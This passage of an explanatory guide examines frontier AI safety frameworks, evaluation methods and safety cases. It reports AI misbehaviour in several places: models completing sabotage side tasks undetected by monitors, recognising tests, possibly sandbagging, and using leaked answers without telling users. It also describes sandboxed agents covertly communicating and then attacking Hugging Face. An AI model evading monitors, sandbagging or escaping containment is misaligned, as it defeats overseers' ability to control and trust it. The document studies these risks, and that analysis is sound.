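| Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
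| Models with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly sabotage efforts to prevent a later catastrophe | Report on capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, measured for now in AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review | Arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the models themselves |

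The two columns show the difference between promise and aspiration. In the second row, Anthropic says that the industry probably needs security near RAND level 4 but commits itself only to security at least as strong as ASL-3. For the first and third rows, it expects to meet its own recommendations, "although we cannot make guarantees". The plan draws partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Much of the rest depends on its Risk Reports, recurring public reports on the danger from its models as a whole. Anthropic no longer has a duty to pause development, but since version 3.1 it has stated that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

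The fourth threshold is the most exact. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. A footnote explains what doubling means. If computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81.

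OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress at about five times its 2024 speed. Anthropic's threshold appears lower, although the two companies measure progress differently. If AI made research three times as fast, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold and OpenAI would not, unless OpenAI already had a superhuman research agent. But OpenAI's required response is stricter, because it has to stop while Anthropic has to study, log and report, so Anthropic's lower threshold doesn't by itself make its framework more demanding.

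### Other developers, and those with nothing comparable

In 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft its Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon its Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI its Risk Management Framework. The table describes those versions, and its last three columns show whether METR found each element when it compared the policies in December 2025. METR defines a halting condition as a commitment to stop developing a model if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections. All four companies may have revised their frameworks since, partly because California's law on frameworks took effect in January 2026.

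| Company | Risk areas | Main promise | Halting condition | Thorough elicitation | Timing of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Withhold a model rated high; stop developing one rated critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; autonomy | Pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
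| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; automated AI research | No deployment above a threshold without appropriate safeguards | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; loss of control | Keep results on named tests within set limits | No | No | No |

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test. The stage a commitment covers also matters. The promise in Amazon's entry covers only deployment, so the company could keep training a model it had judged too dangerous to sell.

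METR's comparison includes no Chinese company. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments but were among the six signatories that had not published a framework when METR compiled its index. The others were Mistral in France, Inflection in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of China's leading developers, never signed at Seoul. The nearest Chinese equivalent is probably the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It has similar thresholds but doesn't bind the commercial developers.

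If a company has no framework, outsiders have no published threshold to compare its conduct with, though the company may still take precautions.

### Absolute risk and added risk

Two companies can write nearly identical thresholds and end up with very different duties, depending on how they measure risk. Absolute risk is the total danger once a model is in use. Added risk, which companies often call marginal risk, is the increase over a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline used.

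A threshold measured against a baseline fixed in the past doesn't move when other companies' models become more capable. OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares misuse to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to the best models of 2023. If a rival of the invented company Halden released a model that helped novices make nerve agents, a Halden model that did the same would still cross such a threshold.

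Companies usually compare their models with rivals' later, when they decide whether their safeguards are good enough. For misuse, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. For example, it says that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Similarly, its security can be adequate if it matches what other developers use for comparable models. OpenAI's safety advisers also weigh "the baseline risk from other deployments". A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a rival's release if it says so publicly, but OpenAI doesn't have to disclose the ordinary comparison. Meta's 2025 framework included the comparison in the threshold itself, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

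Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI and 3% with the models already on sale, and that Halden's new model would raise it to 3.2%. Halden could not release the model if it had promised to keep the total below 2%, but it could if it had promised only to add no more than 0.25 percentage points to the existing risk.

There is a good case for the second promise. Withholding a model protects few people when criminals can get an equivalent elsewhere, and it deprives defenders of the model. Competitors' actions could also prevent a company that held itself to a fixed total from releasing anything.

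But the allowances add up. If ten companies each add 0.2 percentage points, the risk rises from 1% to 3%, and every one of them has kept its promise. Each can also point to the others as its baseline. A company comparing its safeguards with a rival's must rely largely on what the rival publishes, and it has a commercial reason to judge the rival's safeguards harshly. An extra product can add risk even if it is no more capable than existing ones, because an attacker who fails to get past one company's filters can try the next company's.

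The objections are serious enough that a company that judges its models by added risk should at least publish which models it compared them with and what it assumed about those models' safeguards. Google DeepMind does not promise to publish this information.

### A required outcome or a required process

A company can promise a result, such as keeping attackers from getting help with a weapon, or promise to follow steps, such as running tests, writing a report and having a committee review it.

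OpenAI's central rule is that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This commits the company to the result the public cares about and lets engineers choose the method, but it leaves open how much risk reduction is sufficient. Although *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, found version 2 clearer than its predecessor, it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI does promise to set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but it sets them separately for each deployment, so nobody can look up the pass mark in the framework beforehand.

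Google DeepMind relies more openly on process. For a model at a critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The "appropriate governance function" must then agree before a general release. The company admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic also centres its recommendations for the industry on a "strong argument", and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

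Outsiders can check whether a company followed a promised process more easily than whether it achieved a promised outcome, provided that the company publishes something. For example, they can see whether a Risk Report came out. But a company can complete every step and still reach a bad conclusion without breaking its promise. If a promised outcome is worded vaguely, a company may break its promise without anyone being able to prove it.

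A measurable outcome avoids some of this. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit of fewer than one answer in twenty to restricted questions on its tests. This is easy to check, but the bar is low, because a model that answers one question in twenty-five would pass, and a user can keep asking. The limit also doesn't cover questions phrased in ways the testers didn't think of. Halden's four weeks of failed attacks would be a better test, since outsiders do the testing and choose their own methods. But Halden still decides how skilled those outsiders need to be and how much computing power they get.

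## How evaluations test whether a threshold has been reached

Halden's threshold is unusually easy to test. The company builds its replica of a power grid's control network, sets the model to work on it and sees whether it gets in. Most real thresholds have no such direct test. For example, nobody can check whether a model would help novices make a biological weapon by asking volunteers to make one. Developers have to measure something safer and use the result to argue whether the model has reached the threshold. They publish the results, and usually part of the argument, in a system card, the report released with a model.

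### From a threshold to a verdict

The argument starts with a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what they already have and where they would get stuck. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes weapons work as skilled, slow and prone to failure. On that account, a model adds most of its danger by helping someone repeatedly over a long period, so testing whether it will recite a single chemical formula would measure the wrong thing.

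Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run and resemble part of the threat. For biology, Anthropic has used written plans, multiple-choice questions about viruses, and design exercises with harmless viruses. Each proxy omits some part of the threat. A good written plan, for example, doesn't show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

The next step is elicitation. OpenAI promises in its framework to test a model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to release the weights, its testers may also need to retrain the model for the dangerous task, because attackers could do the same.

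The company should decide what score would matter before it sees the results, since a team that already knows its model's score will be tempted to set the threshold just above it. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds". For two long virology tasks in 2025, Anthropic counted a score under 50% towards ruling the capability out and a score over 80% towards ruling it in. Anything in between meant more evaluation was needed.

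People then have to decide what the scores mean. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews them and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment". Some judgement is unavoidable, because a test may be broken or too easy. But it also lets a company set a score in advance and then explain away a result that reaches it, so a card deserves a closer reading wherever the verdict doesn't match the score.

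The last part is a safety margin, the gap between the score that triggers a response and the score at which the company thinks the danger is real. It has to cover measurement errors and improvements after release. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after their release.

### What a low score can rule out

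A high score on a sound test is fairly direct evidence of capability, since the model did the task. A low score shows only that these testers, with their tools and time, didn't get the model to do it. If Halden's staff gave their model one afternoon and no hacking software, and it failed to enter the replica, they would learn very little about what an attacker could do with a month and a full set of tools. A test meant to show that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out evaluation, and it is only as reliable as the testers' elicitation.

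Even with perfect elicitation, the number of attempts limits what a run of failures can prove. Suppose Halden's model tries the replica 30 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of this happening would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Evaluators usually look for the highest success rate that would still produce no successes one time in twenty. For *n* independent trials, that means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large *n* the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*. So 30 failures are consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%, while 300 failures lower that limit to about 1%.

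A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. The same model would record no successes in a 30-trial test about 74% of the time. A company could therefore run the test honestly, report no successes, and release a model that is almost certain to succeed for anyone who runs it 500 times.

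This arithmetic has limits. Attempts by one model are rarely independent. For example, a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge may fail all 500 times. The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. On a set of "creative biology" questions in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average, because someone who needed the model's help couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That is reasonable for biology but would be a poor argument in hacking, where the attacker finds out almost at once whether a break-in worked. A failed attempt can also set off an alarm, after which the attacker may not be able to try again.

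### A biological uplift study

An uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without one. Anthropic gives the control group internet access, reasoning that this is the easiest alternative to get. For Opus 4, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

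The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, it had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. All participants, including those with a model, had critical failures.

These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86 times, above the lower line. Anthropic gives the control score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If 13 points is the standard deviation among nine people, the average is uncertain by about 4 points, which is enough to move the result across the line by chance. No model could have reached the upper line of 5 times, because with the control group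 at 25%, a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the gap between the two groups' scores.

Later trials have the same basic design. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card that Anthropic (2026) published for Claude Mythos Preview in April, average scores in a virology trial rose from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with it. The increase was again about 2.5 times, this time with a much stronger model, but the two trials are too different for the ratios to be comparable. The average number of critical failures, which may be more informative, was 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6 and 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview.

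A model that helps a novice write a better plan may not help them much in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. 77 of the novices could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

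This result is good evidence that written tests can exaggerate the help novices get, but too few people finished to show that models didn't help. The data are consistent with a success rate in the group with models anywhere from about a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times it. The group with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Their pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one or show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

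Such studies are expensive and still rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with running one by July 2025. Computer-based studies are cheaper but can also be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people without a science background for its written tasks and 47 people with a science background for its coding tasks.

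### A cyber evaluation

Hacking is easier to test than weapons work because the real activity happens on a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with tighter and looser safeguards, respectively. Its cyber tests include ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a usable attack. The test has 16 steps grouped in five tiers, ranging from making a program crash to running code of the model's choosing on the target.

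Partial credit is useful in a rule-out evaluation. A pass-or-fail test would give zero both to a model that can't find the flaw and to one that is a single step from a working attack. Scoring 16 steps lets the company see models getting closer to a working attack before one succeeds.

Mythos 5.1, tested with its safeguards off, did substantially better on ExploitBench than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still placed it in the lower of two cyber risk tiers. Anthropic defines the upper tier as conducting operations completely and autonomously with new offensive capabilities, and said it had not yet seen novel capabilities of that kind. No ExploitBench score marks the boundary, so an outsider can see that the model is getting closer but can't calculate how close. The tiers come from the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the law, and its voluntary policy has no cyber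 threshold.

A related test, LinuxArena, measures whether a model can do damage without being noticed. The model gets an ordinary job on a real Linux machine and an instruction to complete a harmful side task, such as weakening a firewall, while a second AI model monitors it. Anthropic searched automatically for the prompts that made each model stealthiest and reported the best result, which is the right way to test for the worst case. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview scored 15% in both settings, but against a weaker monitor, so the real improvement in stealth is probably larger than these figures show.

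### A test of automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on whether models could replace its research staff or double the speed of AI progress. No short test can show that directly, so Anthropic built an indirect one, called CoBench, from its own records. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a technical problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found.

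Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and perhaps much more. A score well under 85% is evidence that the model can't replace the staff, but a score of 90% wouldn't show that it could, because finding faults is only part of research. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85% and slightly below Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this sort of work. Anthropic suggested that it may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget. If so, the test understated its ability, though Anthropic doubted that the effect was large.

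The most important evidence in Anthropic's verdict was its staff's experience. They had used the model every day before release, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This is useful evidence because daily work covers far more than a benchmark does, but nobody outside the company can check it, and the staff work for the company selling the model.

METR provided a partial check, though it said it wasn't verifying compliance with any particular threshold. It spent ten business days with the model, ran three research tasks, and looked at Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, mainly because the model's research judgement was still below expert level. METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had earlier overestimated how much Mythos Preview sped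 up their work, which is a reason for caution about staff impressions in general.

### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

A company may strengthen its protections without knowing whether a model has reached a threshold. In the best-known case, Anthropic judged early in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its weapons threshold to release under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold. It decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger ASL-3 protections whether or not it had shown by then that they were necessary.

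That model was Opus 4. The table gives its main results from tests relevant to ASL-3, alongside those for Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in written weapons plans | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
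| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Multiple-choice virology | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A complete design for one pathogen that gets past several screening methods | Not met | Not met |

The results were mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 passed the line for ruling the capability in. But it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, and its uplift was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. The deciding evidence came from outside experts, some of whom told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Deloitte's staff, however, also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

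Anthropic said that 2.53 was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3, and that it would apply the protections as a precaution. It could have cited the same figure as a reason not to apply them. The protections were filters that screened conversations for help with biological weapons, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, even though both of the model's virology scores fell in the range that called for more evaluation.

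Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents the decision as erring on the side of caution, which the company's policy allowed. But it also explains that the policy *required* stronger protections even if Anthropic had merely "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, so the protections became an obligation once the tests came back unclear. The decision to start preparing months earlier was voluntary and is probably more impressive, because without that preparation Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking its policy and delaying its best model.

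The episode shows that an if-then commitment can work when the evidence is uncertain, and that a company will keep one even when that means running filters that use extra computing power and block some legitimate users. It isn't evidence that Opus 4 could have helped anyone make a weapon. It also doesn't show whether the protections were good enough. And because they were ready when the model launched, we don't know whether Anthropic would have held it back without them.

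Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2. Sixteen months later, it wrote of the far more capable Mythos 5.1 that it was still "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, but it treats its recent models as though they do. It also wrote that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. This sensibly lets its testers concentrate on the next threshold, but the public may never learn when, or whether, a model crossed the first one.

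### How an evaluation can mislead

Faults in testing can make a model look less dangerous or more dangerous than it is. The difference matters because a fault that exaggerates danger doesn't undermine a finding that the model is below the threshold.

Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. On a task that involved designing genetic sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 reports of earlier attempts, twelve times as many hours and twice as much text to work with, and it improved on every measure. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of its models is still difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers. This is mildly reassuring about what novices could do, but it also means the testers may have missed things that a more skilful user would find.

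A saturated test is one on which models already score so high that the results can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Such results may lead evaluators to conclude that a model is dangerous, but more often they lead to no conclusion. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average on the multiple-choice virology test, so Opus 4's passing it too added little evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests in this area had saturated quickly. Anthropic has stopped running many of its automated AI research tasks because recent models beat the best human scores on them. Dropping a useless test is reasonable, but Anthropic replaced these tasks largely with staff judgement, which is harder for outsiders to assess.

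Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the questions in its training data, or it may find the solution during the test. In coding tasks where the files contained the answer, Anthropic found that 70.1% of the time Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user. One defence is to test with unpublished material, as Anthropic did with virus sequences from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics.

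#### Models that recognise a test

Models are increasingly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mix of test and real transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%; guessing would give 50%. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The results also depended on elicitation, as asking every model the same fixed set of questions understated this ability by up to 8 points.

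That experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites evidence that they also do so unprompted. Researchers found internal signs that models recognized a test on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Evaluators who looked only at what a model writes would miss much of this recognition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treated the rate as a lower bound.

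Recognizing a test matters most when the test measures how a model chooses to behave, and it usually makes the model look safer. When Anthropic suppressed signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some scenarios. But recognition can also make a model look less safe. Anthropic found cases in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 internally treated a scenario as a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway.

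Researchers disagree about how much this distorts the results. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that recognising tests had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment suggesting a larger effect, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly.

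The newest figures make "modest" harder to accept without more detail. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for test recognition in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On Anthropic's scale, a 6 means that recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The most useful number would be how much behaviour changes when testers suppress the recognition, which Anthropic has shown it can measure.

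#### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the most worrying fault on the list because better elicitation may not fix it. OpenAI's framework lists two possible responses, finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do.

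Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 500 of Mythos 5.1's transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests. A grader model scored none of them above 1 out of 10. By the rule of three (3/*n*), the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% in the biology tests and 1% in the cyber tests. Those limits apply only to sandbagging that a reader could notice in the transcript. In the same system card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its own reasoning, so the audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

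#### Testing a different version

Developers often test an early snapshot of a model, or a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse. Human studies take weeks, so they often start before the model is finished, and refusals would hide what the model can do. An early snapshot will usually understate the final model's ability, and Anthropic said this had probably happened in Sonnet 4's uplift trial. On one virology task, the final Claude 4 models beat their helpful-only versions, even though a helpful-only version should show more ability than the released model.

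In the September 2026 card, Anthropic ruled out the higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon, largely because experts found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas and was poor at strategy. Those experts had generally used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It says that it sees similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence. The card is also inconsistent about which version was tested. Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in the section on the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that several scores came from the earlier one.

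### A checklist for the evaluation part of a system card

1. **Threat.** Which threshold does each test bear on, and what sort of attacker does the company have in mind?
2. **Passing score.** Did the company set one before the test? Could a model actually reach it?
3. **Version.** Did testers use the final model or an earlier snapshot, and were its safeguards on or off?
4. **Effort.** What tools, time, prompts and number of attempts did the model get, and would a serious attacker have more?
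5. **Sample size.** If there were no successes, what is 3 divided by the number of trials? If there was a control group, would a small change in its average reverse the verdict?
6. **Average or best.** Which one did the company report, and could an attacker tell a good answer from a bad one?
7. **Saturation and leaks.** Had older models already passed the test? Could this one have found the answers?
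8. **Recognition.** How often did the model recognise the test, and how did its behaviour change when testers suppressed that?
9. **Sandbagging.** Did anyone look for it, and did they examine the model's internals or only what it wrote?
10. **Judgement.** Where the verdict departs from the scores, does it lean towards caution or towards release, and does the company explain why?
11. **Wording.** Did the company find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it didn't, or fail to rule it out? The summary may be firmer than the detail. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic's summary has Mythos 5.1 possessing the lower level of weapons capability, while the section on test results concludes only that it "may" cross that threshold.

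## Who decides that safeguards are sufficient

Once Halden's model has broken into the replica power grid, the company knows that the model is dangerous and has to decide whether its filters are good enough. Halden at least promised a test, in which outsiders must attack the filters for four weeks and fail. Most developers promise only that their safeguards will be sufficient, and their own managers decide what that means. To judge such a decision, an outsider needs to know what evidence the company was required to provide and who could reject it.

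### What a company has to show

A customer may misuse a dangerous model, the model may do something nobody authorised, or a thief may copy its weights. A safeguard against one of these risks may do nothing about the others, so each risk needs separate evidence that its safeguards are sufficient.

For misuse, OpenAI lists three claims a developer might try to establish. The first is that the model refuses dangerous requests so reliably that even jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) don't work. The second is that monitoring catches malicious users before they do harm on an unacceptable scale. The third is that everyone with access is trustworthy. A developer can rely on one claim where another is weak. For example, if Halden offered its model only to the security staff of five electricity companies, it could use looser filters than a public chatbot needs, but it would have to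 check carefully who those staff were.

For unauthorised action, OpenAI lists five possible claims: the model can't carry out the harm on its own, its values would stop it, it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, people or other AI systems would catch it in time, or it lacks the necessary access. The first is probably the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it can find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. The claims about values and instructions depend on how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and a model that recognises tests may behave better during them. Oversight and restricted access are supposed to work even if the model's values are bad.

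A company's claim that its model weights are secure against theft means little unless it says which thieves it has in mind. For the lower of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends precautions, such as central control of outside software and updates, against "opportunistic theft". For the higher one, it wants the industry to protect against well-resourced teams. The argument that safeguards prevent misuse depends on this security, because a thief who runs the weights on other computers faces no filters, monitoring or account checks, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

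### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

Under OpenAI's framework, staff list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, and describe in a Safeguards Report how well those safeguards work. They must also estimate the remaining risk and note any important limitations. The safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently".

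On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this standard. Part of its evidence was a set of jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and the framework gives no way to tell whether that rate is acceptable.

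OpenAI could reasonably answer that refusals are only one layer. Suppose a separate filter catches 95% of what the model lets through (an invented figure). If the two layers fail independently, about 0.4% of attempts get past both (0.085 × 0.05), or one in 235. But layers often share weaknesses. If wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter half the time, the rate is about 4%, or one in 24. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a list of separate scores, so a good Safeguards Report has to explain how the layers fail together.

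There are decent reasons for not writing a number into the framework. Attackers change their methods, and a company may offer the same model to vetted testers one month and to the public the next. The drawback, as with any vaguely worded outcome, is that outsiders can't prove a breach. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reached the conclusion in their title by affordance analysis, which separates what a policy demands from what it allows. They seem right about the text, since OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisers' recommendations. Their conclusion would be too harsh as a prediction of what OpenAI will do, because the company did delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

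Governments haven't set their own standard for when safeguards are sufficient. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned in October that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It also said it wasn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

### Safety cases

A safety case lets other people inspect the judgement that safeguards are sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular setting, so an argument that a system is safe for one use doesn't automatically cover another. A useful safety case contains a claim, an argument for it, the evidence, and the conditions under which it would fail. Here is one of OpenAI's results for Astra, laid out in that form as an illustration. OpenAI didn't present the result this way.

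- **Claim:** During hacking evaluations, Astra won't attack the systems around it instead of doing its task.
- **Argument:** A model inclined to do this would probably do it when the task is nearly impossible and a forbidden shortcut is available.
- **Evidence:** OpenAI created such situations from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation that its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests. Astra never did.
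- **Fails if:** Astra recognised the tests, the real shortcuts look different from the ones OpenAI planted, later training changes the model's behaviour, or there were too few tests to rule out a low rate.

Companies are most tempted to leave out the last entry. Without it, a reader can't tell which new fact should reopen the decision.

A safety case can also fail because its scope is too narrow. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They leave some risks unaddressed if the boundary is too small, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too big. The attack on Hugging Face shows what a small boundary can miss. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged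 more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack. An argument that each agent was safe in its own sandbox, or sealed-off environment, would have failed once the agents could communicate.

Long doubts that these methods work for advanced AI at all. Engineers usually assure a system for a specific environment and its intended use. Neither restriction suits a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, sometimes to cause harm.

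The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for making that argument about hacking. OpenAI can't make this argument for Astra, so it has to argue from safeguards and behaviour, which are harder to measure.

A safety case that stays inside the company may improve the company's decision, but outsiders have to take the result on trust. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

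### OpenAI's guidelines for training and release

OpenAI applied the idea to models still in training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

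The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn carried a detailed account by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It describes these steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
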